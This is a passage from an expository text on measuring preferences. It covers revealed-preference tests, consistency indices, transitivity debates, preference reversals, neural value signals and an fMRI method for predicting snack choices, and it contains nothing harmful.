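With paired choices, the experimenter can check any three options for circles, such as choosing A over B, B over C, and C over A. Three pairs have eight possible patterns of answers, and two of these are circular, so someone choosing at random would produce a circle in a quarter of all triples on average. Ten snacks contain 120 triples, so random choices would produce 30 circles on average, and a participant with three is far more consistent than chance.

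Three circles don't prove that the participant's values are circular either. The woman choosing among chocolate, an apple and crisps has values in a consistent order, and her choices follow the logit rule. If she chooses once from each pair, her answers still have about a 13% chance of forming a circle.

Purchases need a different test, because prices determine what else the person could have bought. The usual test is the generalised axiom of revealed preference, which extends Samuelson's condition to chains of purchases. A purchase reveals a preference for the chosen basket over any basket that cost the same or less at the time, and a strict preference over any that cost less. The axiom rules out any chain of purchases in which each basket is revealed preferred to the next and the last is revealed strictly preferred to the first.

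Suppose apples cost $1 and bags of crisps $2, and a man buys one apple and two bags of crisps for $5. Two apples and one bag would have cost $4, so he reveals a strict preference for the basket with more crisps. The next week, apples cost $2 and crisps $1, and he buys two apples and one bag. Again he spends $5 when the other basket would have cost $4, so this time he reveals a strict preference for the basket with more apples. No ordering in which he likes having more of each good can explain both purchases.

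In 1967, the economist Sydney Afriat proved that a person's purchases satisfy the axiom if and only if some continuous utility function that increases with the amount of each good explains all of them. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, point out that without the requirement that more is better, the theory could explain any purchases, since a person who is indifferent between all baskets might buy any of them.

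Real data often violate the axiom at least once, so researchers usually measure how badly. Afriat's efficiency index does this by ignoring comparisons in which the rejected basket was only slightly cheaper. For a number e between 0 and 1, a purchase counts as revealing a preference only if the other basket cost at most e times what the person spent. The index is the highest e at which no contradiction remains. The man's purchases contradict each other when $4 is less than e × $5, so his index is 0.8, as if he had wasted up to a fifth of his budget.

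Another measure, the money pump index, is the profit a trader could make from him, as a share of sales. The trader buys each basket in the week when it costs $4 and sells it to him in the week when he pays $5 for it. The profit is $2 on sales of $10, so the index is 20%.

### How consistent people are

In *Who Is (More) Rational?*, Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2013) gave 1,182 Dutch adults 25 decisions online. In each, participants divided points between two accounts at varying rates of exchange, knowing that the computer would pay out only one account, each equally likely to be chosen. The average efficiency index was 0.881. It was 0.954 in an earlier laboratory study of 93 students and staff at Berkeley, even though those participants made 50 decisions and so had more chances to contradict themselves.

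Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?*, gave 22 similar decisions to 1,055 supermarket customers in southern China and found an average consistency score of 0.941. About 28% of the customers never violated the axiom. Only 1.5% of simulated random choosers scored above 0.9. In a brain-imaging study by Kurtz-David, Persitz and colleagues (2019), *The neural computation of inconsistent choice behavior*, every participant violated the axiom, but the median participant did so only 59 times, compared with about 4,570 times for a simulated random chooser. People's choices in these tasks are therefore close to an ordering, but usually don't match one perfectly.

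An ordering can have a high index without making sense. Someone who put all their points in the same account every time would score a perfect 1, even though this often means buying the more expensive of two equally likely payments. To test for this, Choi and colleagues added a mirror image of each participant's decisions, with the accounts and their prices swapped, and the average index fell to 0.733.

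Consistency in one task also doesn't imply consistency in another. Chen and colleagues had two years of supermarket records for the customers in their experiment, and calculated the index from their monthly purchases of meat and vegetables. The average was 0.946, almost the same as in the experiment, but customers' scores in the two settings were uncorrelated. The high supermarket average is also weaker evidence of consistency than it appears, because when the researchers shuffled each customer's spending shares across months, they could distinguish the real purchases from the shuffled ones for only 23% of customers, compared with 77% in the experiment.

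Even within the laboratory, the index is a poor measure of individuals. In *Influence of memory processes on choice-consistency*, participants' scores on two sets of choices had a correlation of −0.03. The paper suggests this is because the index depends entirely on a person's worst contradiction, so one slip of the mouse can determine the score. Choi and colleagues did find that people had 15 to 19% more wealth for each standard deviation increase in score, after accounting for factors such as income and education. Random error in the index would tend to hide such a relationship rather than create it, so the relationship may well be real. But for Kross's purposes, the index is more useful for checking a set of choices than for selecting consistent people. An experimenter has to test participants on faces to find out whether they have an ordering of faces.

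### Circles that are not noise

Some contradictions may have a pattern. In a 1969 experiment, Amos Tversky asked people to choose between pairs of bets from a set of five. The bets ranged from a 7 in 24 chance of winning $5.00 to an 11 in 24 chance of winning $4.00, with the chance rising by 1 in 24 and the prize falling by 25 cents at each step. Participants saw the chances as sectors of a wheel, and neighbouring bets looked almost equally likely to win, so some participants chose the one with the bigger prize. When they compared the two ends of the range, the difference in chances was obvious and they chose the likelier win. Their majority choices over twenty repetitions therefore formed a cycle. Tversky had selected the eight participants from a group of eighteen because they seemed prone to such cycles, so his results don't show how common the cycles are.

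Kross's look-alike stimuli might produce the same pattern, since they would differ in small steps, like the cups of coffee that each have one more grain of sugar than the last.

In *Transitivity of preferences* (2011), Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober reconsidered Tversky's data and more than 20 other studies of humans and animals, and disputed the evidence that preferences are intransitive. They argued that a person whose ranking changes could have a transitive ranking at every moment and still make circular choices on average. Suppose a woman ranks three bets in the order A, B, C a third of the time, B, C, A another third, and C, A, B the rest. She then chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two times in three.

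A stricter test adds up these three frequencies. Any transitive ranking agrees with one or two of the statements "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A". If the woman always has some transitive ranking in mind, the sum must therefore lie between 1 and 2, and in her case it is exactly 2. For someone who always chose in the same circle, it would be 3 or 0, depending on the direction. Tversky's data broadly pass this test, and Regenwetter and colleagues concluded that they contain no unambiguous evidence of intransitive preferences. In *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*, Ranyard and Taylor review six replications of the lottery task and report that early ones supported Tversky but later ones cast doubt on the strength of the evidence.

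This only partly helps Kross, because a woman who switches between three rankings is never irrational but has no single ordering to measure. If each bet had one stable value and the errors were independent, as in the logit rule, her majority choices could not form a cycle. An experimenter looking for one value per option in the brain should therefore check the majority choices even if the data pass the test that Regenwetter and colleagues prefer.

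### When asking changes the answer

A harder problem is that two methods can give opposite rankings. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of preference between bids and choices in gambling decisions*, asked 261 male undergraduates to choose between the two bets in each of several pairs and later to bid for each bet separately. One bet in each pair had a better chance of winning, and the other had a larger prize. A typical pair might be a 90% chance of $4 and a 30% chance of $12, both worth $3.60 on average. Students who chose the bet with the better chance often bid more for the one with the larger prize.

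Lichtenstein and Slovic thought that people who name a price start from the amount they could win and adjust it downwards, usually not far enough. A choice between two bets has no such starting point, so the prize has less influence. *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, their follow-up in Las Vegas, also found the reversals among casino customers betting real money, including on bets that lose money on average.

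People can also rank the same gambles differently when they rate their attractiveness than when they price them (Mellers, Ordonez and Birnbaum, 1992). The paper proposes that people roughly add the value of the chance of winning to the value of the prize when they rate, but multiply the two when they price. Suppose one gamble scores 9 for its chance and 3 for its prize, while another scores 4 and 7. Adding favours the first gamble by 12 to 11, but multiplying favours the second by 28 to 27. If this is right, people value chances and prizes the same way in both tasks but combine those values differently, so repeating the tasks will not make the two rankings agree.

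The milkshake experiment shows that choices and bids can match well when the options are similar and familiar. Gambles may produce unusually poor agreement because the prize is already in dollars, which gives people a starting point for a price. Still, when a model is trained on bids and tested on choices, some errors may arise because a participant's bids and choices disagree. It would be safer to collect some bids and some choices from each participant and count the reversals before using either.

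Choosing may also alter what people like. In 1956, Jack Brehm asked women to rate household appliances, let them choose one of two to keep, and had them rate the appliances again. Ratings rose for the chosen appliance and fell for the rejected one. Psychologists took this as evidence that people justify a choice by changing their preferences, and many experiments repeated the finding. If so, 504 choices between milkshakes would partly create the ordering they are meant to measure.

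Keith Chen and Jane Risen showed in 2010 that the same result can appear when preferences do not change. For example, everyone might rate two appliances 6, even though half the people really value the toaster at 6.5 and the blender at 5.5, and the other half the reverse. If everyone then chooses the appliance they prefer and rates both again, and the errors average out this time, the chosen appliance gets 6.5 and the rejected one 5.5. The ratings move apart by a point because the choices reflected preferences that the first ratings did not capture.

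The remedy is a control group that rates everything twice before choosing. Any spread between chosen and rejected items in that group can't be an effect of the choice, and Chen and Risen found such a spread. In the same year, Keise Izuma and colleagues used this kind of control in a brain-imaging study of food choices and still found that people liked foods less after rejecting them. So the effect is probably real but smaller than the older experiments suggested. It doesn't seem to have affected the milkshake results much. If choosing had strengthened people's preferences, their choices near the points of indifference should have become more one-sided with repetition, but Pastor-Bernier and colleagues found no trend over six repeats.

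### The best score a predictor could get

Repeating some of the choices shows how many mistakes to expect even from a perfect model of someone's values. Suppose that for every pair, a person picks their usual favourite with probability q, independently each time. Two repeats agree if the person picks the favourite both times or the other option both times, so the rate of agreement is

q² + (1 − q)²

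If repeats agree 82% of the time, then q, the probability of choosing the favourite, is 0.9, because 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. A predictor can be right on at most 90% of trials, by predicting the favourite every time. This ceiling is higher than the rate of agreement because the model's prediction doesn't vary, whereas a repeat by the same person adds more noise.

The figure of 90% holds only if every pair is equally noisy, which is unlikely. Suppose instead that the person is perfectly consistent on 64% of the pairs and chooses at random on the other 36%. Repeats then agree on all of the consistent pairs and half of the random ones, which again makes 82%. The best predictor is right on the same proportions, so its ceiling is 82% rather than 90%. Other mixtures give ceilings between these two, so an experimenter who repeats each pair only once can place the ceiling only within that range, and needs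 more repeats to narrow it down.

The repeats also have to be independent. If participants remember their earlier answers and stick to them, agreement and the ceiling will both be too high. If they have become full in the meantime, the ceiling will be too low for predicting choices made at one sitting. With 200 repeated pairs, an observed agreement of 82% has a margin of sampling error of about five percentage points, so the ceiling for equally noisy pairs could be between about 87% and 93%.

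The ceiling applies to any predictor that gives the same answer whenever the same pair comes up. A brain recording made just before a particular choice could in principle beat it by detecting the momentary fluctuation that makes the person choose the apple this time. A model that predicts choices from a scan made on another day can't do that. If such a model gets 75% of choices right where the ceiling is 82%, it can improve by only seven percentage points, and a claim of 95% would suggest an error in the analysis.

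## Finding a brain signal that follows the ordering

Once a participant's choices turn out to fit a ranking reasonably well, an experimenter can look for brain activity that follows the same ranking. Finding some is easy, but as Hayden and Niv warned, it may reflect attention or something else that tends to increase with value. To count as a measurement of preference, a signal should pass four tests:

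1. Rank. The signal changes steadily in one direction as the options get better for that person.
2. Equality. It stays the same for two options that the person likes equally, even when they differ physically.
3. Generality. It follows preferences for many kinds of goods on a single scale.
4. Causation. Disturbing it changes what the person chooses.

The rank and equality tests follow from the definition of a utility number, so a signal that passes both could serve as a measurement. Generality matters when the options are as different as a snack and a face. The neural explanation that Kross wanted depends mostly on causation.

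### Rank and a common scale

In 2009, Vikram Chib and colleagues scanned people making decisions about money, snacks and trinkets. According to the literature review *Mapping the Neural Basis of Neuroeconomics with Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging*, activity in one part of the vmPFC rose with the value participants put on each of the three.

Single imaging studies are often too small to establish where a signal is, so researchers pool the locations where each study found its strongest activity and test whether they cluster more tightly than expected by chance. Oscar Bartra, Joseph McGuire and Joseph Kable did this for 206 studies in 2013. *Neural Substrates of Food Valuation and Its Relationship With BMI* used their map to decide where to look for value signals. The map shows that activity in the vmPFC and the front of the ventral striatum reliably rises with value, both for money and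 for primary rewards such as food. In the anterior cingulate cortex and the anterior insula, activity rises with value in some results and falls in others. Activity in these two areas therefore follows the preference ordering poorly, and they may respond to anything important, good or bad.

A meta-analysis by John Clithero and Antonio Rangel also identified the vmPFC and ventral striatum, plus the posterior cingulate cortex, near the back of the brain's midline. Within the vmPFC, concrete rewards such as food tended to activate areas further back than abstract rewards such as money did.

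These maps show that value signals for different goods occur in similar places, but not that the signals share a scale. A region's activity could rise by 2 units for each dollar of cash but by only 1 unit for each dollar's worth of snacks. It would follow value within both categories, but $2 in cash would produce a signal of 4 and a snack worth $3 would produce a signal of 3, which reverses the person's preference. *The Measurement of Subjective Value and Its Relation to Contingent Valuation* found activity that followed preference rankings across four categories of goods in the ventral striatum, the vmPFC and the posterior parietal cortex. The result held when the researchers left out any one of the categories, so it did not depend on a single kind of good, but it does not show that activity rose by the same amount per dollar of value in each category.

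Some kinds of value may not appear in these regions at all. *Neurocomputational mechanisms underlying the subjective value of information* studied how much people valued information they had yet to receive. This value was related to activity in the anterior cingulate cortex, but the researchers found no sign of it in the vmPFC, orbitofrontal cortex or ventral striatum, even with a lenient statistical threshold. The systematic review *Subjective Values in Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* lists as unresolved whether people must always combine everything into one value to make a choice.

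For faces and pictures, the most encouraging result comes from a 2009 experiment by Maël Lebreton and colleagues. They showed people faces, houses and paintings, and asked them on some trials how pleasant each picture was and on others how old it was. Activity in regions including the vmPFC and ventral striatum rose with how much the person liked the picture, even when they were judging its age. An experimenter may therefore be able to measure a person's response to a new face without asking how much they like it, which would avoid some of the ways a question can change the answer.

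A region can follow preferences on average but be of little use for predicting them. In *Appearance Matters* (Van der Laan, De Ridder and colleagues, 2012), twenty women chose between two package designs for the same cookies or dairy product. These designs are close to the look-alike stimuli Kross had in mind. The striatum responded more strongly to the packages the women preferred, but activity patterns in the superior frontal gyrus and a region that processes visual information best predicted their choices.

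### Equal value from different ingredients

The milkshake experiment in the previous section supplies good stimuli for testing equality. In that example, 8 ml of sugary shake was exactly as good as 5 ml of sugary shake plus 1 ml of fatty shake. The second option has less sugary shake, more fatty shake, and a smaller total volume (6 ml instead of 8 ml). A signal for value should be the same for both options, while a signal for any of these quantities would differ.

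*Single-Dimensional Human Brain Signals for Two-Dimensional Economic Choice Options* (Seak, Volkmann and colleagues, 2021) tested this in the 24 people whose indifference curves the earlier experiment had measured. In the scanner, participants saw each of their 15 combinations 24 times, for five seconds each time, and bid for it on 12 of those trials. The researchers looked for areas where activity rose from lower curves to higher ones, and excluded any where it changed along a curve. This left parts of the striatum, the orbitofrontal cortex and the midbrain, which contains many of the neurons that release dopamine, as well as some areas outside the usual reward regions.

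They also compared pairs in which the better combination contained less of one shake. Activity in the striatum and orbitofrontal cortex was higher for the better combination, at least when it was on the highest curve, whereas a signal for that shake alone would have been lower. The midbrain showed the same tendency, but it was not statistically significant.

The evidence for equality is weaker than the evidence for rank, because it consists of failing to find a difference. In the three regions, the differences among combinations on the same curve had p-values between 0.38 and 0.68, which a small experiment can produce even when real differences exist. Reporting how large a difference the data can exclude would be more informative. If the signal rises by 10 units from the lowest curve to the highest, and any change along a curve is probably smaller than 1 unit, the signal is nearly equal along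 the curve for practical purposes. If that change could be as large as 8 units, the experiment provides little evidence of equality. The degrees of freedom also suggest that the analysis treated five measurements from one person as if they came from five people, which can hide small differences.

Recordings from single neurons give stronger evidence that equally preferred options produce equal signals. *Orbitofrontal signals for two-component choice options comply with indifference curves* (Pastor-Bernier, Stasiak and Schultz, 2019) reports recordings from 694 neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex of two monkeys. The monkeys chose between combinations of two drinks, such as blackcurrant and grape juice. At one point, a monkey gave up 0.5 ml of blackcurrant for 0.3 ml of grape. On trials where only one option contained juice, 325 neurons responded to the task. Of these, 139 changed their firing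 between indifference curves but not significantly along a curve, as a value signal should. Another 68 failed this test because their firing changed both between curves and along them. Some neurons followed the amount of only one drink, which may help to explain how the brain combines the parts of an option into a single value.

The researchers checked 585 neuronal responses to combinations they had not used to draw the neurons' indifference curves. More than 90% of the responses fell within the margin of error around the matching curve. They also trained an algorithm to use the neurons' firing to distinguish between combinations. It was right more than 80% of the time for combinations on different curves, but did no better than chance for combinations on the same curve. Its success between curves shows that the recordings were not too noisy to distinguish anything. The researchers had selected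 these neurons partly because their responses did not change along the curves, but the same pattern appeared with unselected neurons.

Of the 139 neurons, 98 fired more for better combinations and 41 fired less. fMRI averages over many neurons, so the responses of the two types will partly cancel if the neurons sit close together. A region whose neurons follow value closely may therefore produce only a weak fMRI signal.

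### Disturbing the signal

In 2006, Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad reported that neurons in monkeys' orbitofrontal cortex follow the value of juices during a choice. *Neuronal origins of reduced accuracy and biases in economic choices* (Shi, Ballesta and colleagues, 2022) divides these neurons into three groups. Offer value cells follow the value of one of the juices on offer, chosen value cells follow the value of the juice the monkey chooses, and chosen juice cells respond to which juice it chooses. Offer value cells seem to represent the input to the decision and the other two groups its output, so the region may contain much of the circuit that makes the choice.

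Padoa-Schioppa's laboratory tested this in 2020 by passing small electric currents through the orbitofrontal cortex of monkeys while they chose. Cells for the two juices sit side by side, so a current excites both. These cells adapt their firing to the range of offers in a session. If one juice comes in amounts worth up to 2 units of value and the other in amounts worth up to 6, the same increase in firing corresponds to three times as much value for the second juice. A weak current should therefore shift choices towards the juice with the wider range, and it did. A stronger current disrupted the values and made choices more variable. The shift is better evidence than the added variability, because almost any damage to a decision circuit will make choices noisier, but few disturbances would shift them in the direction predicted from how the cells adapt. Ballesta, Shi and Padoa-Schioppa (2022),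 in *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices*, conclude that the region also helps compare the options.

In rodents, experiments that silence the region have produced conflicting results. *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice* (Kuwabara, Kang and colleagues, 2020) found that inactivating the lateral orbital area with light changed the relative value of two juices erratically and made choices more variable. But *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice* (Gardner, Conroy and colleagues, 2018) found that silencing the medial part in rats had no effect on choices, and the same group had earlier found no effect for the lateral part. The medial inactivation was clearly effective, because it changed how the same rats behaved in a task that made them work harder for each successive reward. *Orbitofrontal cortex control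 of striatum leads economic decision-making* (Gore, Hernandez and colleagues, 2023) found that rats needed both the ventrolateral part of the region and the dorsomedial striatum for economic choices. The experiments silenced different areas and used different tasks, and nobody has clearly shown which of these differences explains the conflicting results.

In *Inverted activity patterns in ventromedial prefrontal cortex during value-guided decision-making*, Papageorgiou, Sallet and colleagues (2017) studied a preference in monkeys that doesn't simply follow the amount of food. The monkeys learned that one picture led to a piece of fruit, another to a vegetable they liked less, and a third to both. Four healthy monkeys would eat the vegetable, but they chose the picture for both foods over the picture for fruit alone only 18% of the time. Two monkeys with damage to the vmPFC and nearby orbitofrontal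 cortex still preferred fruit to vegetable, but their preference for fruit alone over both was weaker, which oddly brought their choices closer to getting the most food. The damage seems to have disrupted how the monkeys valued the combination, while leaving simpler choices largely intact.

Studies of people with damage to the same area have produced conflicting evidence on whether the damage makes preferences circular. In 2011, Nathalie Camille and colleagues gave patients budgets to spend on combinations of chocolate and juice, and found that the patients violated the generalised axiom of revealed preference more often than people without the damage. The researchers concluded that the area is critical for choosing in line with a consistent set of values. In 2022, Linda Yu, Jason Dana and Joseph Kable had patients choose repeatedly between artworks, between brands of chocolate bar and between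 gambles. The patients changed their minds more often than healthy people, but their choices were consistent with transitive preferences.

Noise alone could produce both results. With the values used earlier for chocolate, an apple and crisps, single choices between each pair form a circle about 13% of the time. If damage halves the differences in value relative to the noise, this rises to about 21%, although the values are still in the same order. Somebody whose values fluctuate more should therefore violate the axiom more often. Yu and colleagues designed their experiment to separate fluctuation from real circularity, so their interpretation seems more likely, though both studies had few patients. If they are right, the vmPFC helps keep an ordering stable, but a person can still have an ordering when much of the area is damaged.

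### Value defined by choice

Most of the evidence so far is circular. Researchers infer an option's value from a person's choices, find brain activity that matches that value, and then use the value to explain the choices. If the activity and the choices disagree, they conclude that the activity does not represent value. Under this rule, brain data could never show that a person chose something they valued less, so the data could not help find a "real" preference that differs from choice.

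Shi and colleagues claim that recordings from neurons can resolve the circularity. Their two monkeys chose between juices in 241 sessions, with the offers appearing together in some trials and one after the other in others. In the sequential trials, the monkeys chose less accurately, favoured the second offer, and favoured their preferred juice more than when the offers appeared together. Choices alone can't show whether the preferred juice became more valuable to them or whether they made more mistakes in its favour.

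To find out, the researchers estimated the juices' relative value from the firing of chosen value cells. When offers come in sequence, these cells follow the value of the offer on the screen, for either juice. If a cell's firing rises by 6 pulses per second for each extra drop of juice A and by 2 for each extra drop of B, then one drop of A is worth three drops of B by this measure. A monkey's choices might imply a ratio of 3 when the offers appear together and 3.5 when they appear in sequence. A neuronal ratio of 3.5 in the sequential trials would then mean that the values themselves had changed, while a ratio of 3 would mean that the extra preference for A arose later.

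Across 52 cells, the neuronal ratios in sequential trials matched the ratios implied by choices in simultaneous trials, and were lower than those implied by choices in sequential trials. Shi and colleagues infer that the monkeys valued the juices the same way in both kinds of trial. They suggest that the monkeys sometimes failed to finish a decision, or forgot it, and fell back on the juice they usually liked better. By the neuronal measure, the monkeys received somewhat less value as a result.

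The argument is good, but the neuronal measure is not fully independent of choice, since researchers originally identified these cells by matching their firing to values inferred from choices. This does not necessarily defeat the argument. People first accepted thermometers because the readings roughly agreed with what felt hot and cold, and later used thermometers to correct those feelings. But a thermometer is useful in a new place only if it works the same way there, and the cells did respond differently in sequential trials, with a narrower range of firing. Taking a ratio cancels any change that affects both juices equally, but not a change that affects only one juice.

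The cells' activity makes it less clear why the monkeys favoured the second offer. Offer value cells did not respond more strongly to a juice when it came second, which suggests that the bias arose during the comparison. In chosen value cells, changes in the neuronal ratio correlated only weakly with the size of the bias (0.2 to 0.3). The average change was close to zero even though both monkeys had a consistent bias, and the researchers say they have no clear interpretation of this.

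For Kross, this research suggests a fairly precise definition of "real" preference as the values a person assigns before noise and bias affect the comparison. Nobody has yet measured those values well enough in healthy people to justify overruling their choices.

### Signals that resemble value

Kross wanted only pleasant stimuli, which makes it hard to rule out salience, or how strongly something grabs attention whether it is good or bad. *Distributed neural representation of saliency controlled value and category* used both rewards and punishments, and still found value signals in the orbitofrontal cortex and the left posterior parietal cortex after accounting for salience. It calculates salience as the squared distance between a pleasantness rating and a neutral point of 5. On a scale from 1 to 9, items rated 1 and 9 both have a salience of 16, and if the ratings are spread evenly, value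 and salience are uncorrelated. But if every item scores from 5 to 9, the saliences are 0, 1, 4, 9 and 16, and their correlation with the ratings is 0.96, which makes the two very difficult to separate. An experimenter could include a few mildly unpleasant items without harming anybody, such as the canned meats and baby foods that Harris, Adolphs and colleagues (2011) used in *Dynamic Construction of Stimulus Values in the Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex*.

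Confidence causes a similar problem. People tend to be surer of their ratings at either end of a scale than in the middle. In 2015, Lebreton and colleagues found that vmPFC activity had one component that rose with value and another that followed confidence. Two faces that someone likes equally could therefore produce different signals because the person is surer about one of them. An experimenter could check for this by also asking for confidence ratings.

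The relationship between value and activity can also reverse. When people choose between two options, vmPFC activity usually rises with the value of the chosen option minus that of the rejected one. Papageorgiou and colleagues scanned their four healthy monkeys and found that vmPFC activity fell as this difference grew. They confirmed this in a second task in which the chances of reward drifted over time. In models of decision circuits, the direction can depend on whether the winning group of neurons stays active after the decision, so a reversed signal may still contain the same information. The direction can also differ between areas of the human brain. *The dorsomedial prefrontal cortex computes task-invariant relative subjective value* found that activity rose with the difference in value in the vmPFC but fell with it in an area higher up, for both delayed and risky rewards.

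Even in one region of the human brain, the signal can change with the time allowed for a decision. Jocham, Furlong and colleagues (2014), in *Dissociable contributions of ventromedial prefrontal and posterior parietal cortex to value-guided choice*, had 28 people choose between gambles for money. Activity in the vmPFC followed the sum of the two values when participants had one second to respond, but the difference between the chosen and rejected values when they had to look at the options for three seconds first. If someone chooses a gamble worth 6 over one worth 4, raising the rejected gamble to 5 increases the sum from 10 to 11 but reduces the difference from 2 to 1, so the signal rises in the first condition and falls in the second. The posterior parietal cortex showed a value difference only under time pressure. When items are presented one at a time, as in the study by Seak and colleagues,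 there is no visible rejected option, although people may still compare each item with the one before.

The vmPFC also overlaps with the default mode network, a set of regions that are more active when people rest than when they work on a demanding task. *A Coordinate-Based Meta-Analysis of Overlaps in Regional Specialization and Functional Connectivity* (Acikalin, Gorgolewski and Poldrack, 2017) combined 466 experiments and found considerable overlap between this network and the value regions. A choice between two very different snacks is easy, so the vmPFC could be more active simply because the person has less to do. Researchers can partly control for this by including response times in the analysis, and the results for both delayed and risky rewards held when they did.

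Sometimes the scanner loses the signal altogether. Air in the sinuses and the tissue next to it respond differently to a magnetic field, so the field varies sharply within each small cube of the image. The hydrogen nuclei that produce the signal fall out of phase, and their contributions cancel. Seak and colleagues reduced the loss by tilting the scan by 30 degrees and adding a magnetic pulse to compensate for the uneven field. Jocham and colleagues used a scanning sequence designed for the orbitofrontal cortex. Before reporting that a person's vmPFC does not follow their preferences, an experimenter should check that the scan recorded a usable signal there.

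### Choosing an instrument

To find out when value affects brain activity, Harris and colleagues had people bid for the chance to eat or avoid 60 foods, then recorded EEG while they rated the same foods. They analysed data from 17 of the 23 people they recruited. Activity related to value appeared 150 to 250 milliseconds after a picture was shown, but they traced it to the vmPFC only from 400 milliseconds onwards. They called this localisation exploratory, and it relied on a standard head model instead of a scan of each participant's head. The early activity could reflect features that help determine value, such as whether a food looks sweet, before the brain has combined them.

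Electrodes inside the skull record brain activity quickly and precisely. In 2020, Alizée Lopez-Persem and colleagues analysed recordings from 36 people with epilepsy and found activity in the vmPFC and lateral orbitofrontal cortex that rose with how much the patients liked an item. They detected this signal for several categories of items, and also while the patients were doing a distracting task. The recordings also contained a signal related to confidence, so better equipment does not solve that problem.

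| Instrument | Main advantage for measuring preferences | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| fMRI | Records the vmPFC and ventral striatum together in healthy people | Slow, loses signal near the sinuses, and averages neurons that respond in opposite directions |
| EEG | Separates early responses from later ones, and costs less | Locates the vmPFC poorly and records little from the ventral striatum |
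| Intracranial recording | Measures fast, local activity, and the electrodes can sometimes also stimulate | Limited to patients, with electrodes placed for medical reasons |

For healthy volunteers, fMRI is probably the best starting point, because it can record from the two regions where the evidence on rank is strongest. But both non-invasive methods depend heavily on repetition. Seak and colleagues showed each milkshake combination 24 times, and Harris and colleagues showed each food 12 times. For Kross's new stimuli, a predictor must either work from a single noisy response or learn what the person is likely to prefer from repeated responses to other items.

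## Training a predictor and testing it on unseen items

To predict choices between stimuli that a person has never seen, an experimenter must use one set of items to fit a rule that turns brain responses into choices, then apply that rule to another set. Smith and colleagues did this with snacks in an experiment published in 2014. Their experiment is a good model for anyone attempting Kross's test because they described their failures as well as their successes.

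### Recording responses before anyone chooses

Smith and colleagues call their general approach non-choice revealed preference. An experimenter records people's reactions to many options while they are not choosing, then has them make real choices among the options the experimenter can supply. The experimenter works out how the reactions relate to the choices and uses this to forecast choices among the remaining options. The reactions could be answers to hypothetical questions, changes in pupil size or brain activity. Smith and colleagues began with whole-brain fMRI because it captures more of a person's reaction than cheaper measures do.

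They avoided scanning people during the choice because the approach is meant for choices that nobody can observe. Kross's test is easier in this respect because the experimenter can make the new stimuli, offer them to people and check every forecast.

Thirty-five people went without food for four hours, then viewed pictures of 100 snacks one at a time in a scanner. Each picture stayed on the screen for 2.75 seconds, followed by a small cross for 8.25 seconds, which gave the slow blood-oxygen signal time to develop. Every snack appeared three times, so the viewing took 55 minutes plus breaks. Occasionally a different food appeared and participants had to say whether it was sweet or salty. They answered in time on 93% of these trials, so most were probably paying attention. Eight people moved their heads by more than 2 mm during a run, and the researchers discarded their data, leaving 27 participants.

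Participants knew that they would have to eat at least three spoonfuls of one of the foods, but they didn't learn until after the scan that they would choose between them. There was a 50% chance that one of their choices, picked at random, would determine what they ate. If they had expected to choose, they might have started comparing snacks in the scanner, and the recordings would no longer have been non-choice responses.

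### From 45,000 voxels to a probability

Each participant's grey matter contained about 45,000 voxels, the 3 mm wide cubes that make up the fMRI image. For every voxel, the researchers subtracted the response common to all the snacks and averaged the remainder across the three showings of each snack. Then, for each pair of snacks A and B, they subtracted the response to B from the response to A.

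The model is the logit choice rule with a score s, calculated from these differences, in place of the difference in value:

P(A over B) = 1/(1 + exp(−s)), where s = γ₀ + γ₁d₁ + γ₂d₂ + …

Here d₁ is the difference in response in the first voxel, γ₁ is that voxel's weight, and γ₀ is a constant. Suppose γ₀ is 0 and only three voxels have nonzero weights, which are 0.5, 0.3 and −0.4. If the response to chocolate minus the response to an apple is 1.2, 1.5 and 0.5 in those voxels, the score is 0.60 + 0.45 − 0.20 = 0.85. The predicted probability that the person will choose chocolate is then 1/(1 + exp(−0.85)), or about 70%.

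The weights are hard to estimate because the researchers had 45,000 of them and only 48 choices. Even if the voxels contained only independent noise, the best of them would have a correlation of a little over 0.5 with the choices. Giving weight to such a voxel is overfitting, because it improves the fit to the 48 choices but makes predictions about other snacks worse.

Smith and colleagues controlled it with a method called LASSO (least absolute shrinkage and selection operator), which Robert Tibshirani introduced in 1996. It chooses the weights that maximise

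(1/T) Σ [y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)] − λ Σ |γ|

The first sum measures how well the model fits the T = 48 training pairs, where y is 1 if the person chose A and 0 if they chose B, and p is the predicted probability of A. A pair contributes −0.36 if the model gave a 70% probability to the snack the person chose, −0.69 if it gave 50%, and −4.6 if it gave 1%, so confident mistakes lower the sum sharply. The second sum adds up the absolute values of the voxel weights, and λ sets the penalty per unit of weight.

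A voxel's weight therefore stays at exactly zero unless moving it away from zero would improve the fit by more than λ per unit, which is not the case for most voxels. Ridge regression, an older method, penalises the squares of the weights instead. That penalty barely increases as a weight first moves away from zero, so nearly every voxel keeps a nonzero weight. The LASSO models used about 21 voxels on average.

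The researchers also had to choose the penalty λ. A value that is too low allows overfitting, while one that is too high removes useful voxels. They used cross-validation, which simulates a test on new items without using the real test items. They split the training pairs into five parts, fitted the model on four parts with many values of λ, and checked its predictions on the remaining part, repeating this until each part had been held out once. They kept the λ that gave the most correct predictions.

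Before running LASSO, they also kept only the 1% of voxels whose responses in the training pairs differed most clearly between chosen and rejected snacks. The success rate on the test pairs was 61.3% with this step and 59.3% without it, a difference that chance could easily explain.

The researchers held out two of a participant's 50 pairs, fitted the model on the other 48, and predicted the choices in the two. Repeating this 25 times produced one prediction for every pair. Participants chose the snack on the left 53% of the time, and the researchers didn't want the model to benefit from that habit, so they labelled the snacks A and B such that the person had chosen A in exactly 25 pairs. Holding out just one of those 25 pairs would leave 24 choices of A and 25 of B in the training data, and a model that had learned nothing about the snacks would lean towards B, the wrong answer. The researchers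 kept the training data balanced by holding out one pair where the person chose A and one where the person chose B.

### Why the test snacks had to be new

The first ten usable participants chose from 200 pairs drawn at random from the 100 snacks, so each snack appeared in four pairs on average. The model predicted well over 80% of their held-out choices, which the researchers thought was implausibly high. They traced the problem to snacks that appeared in both the training pairs and the test pairs.

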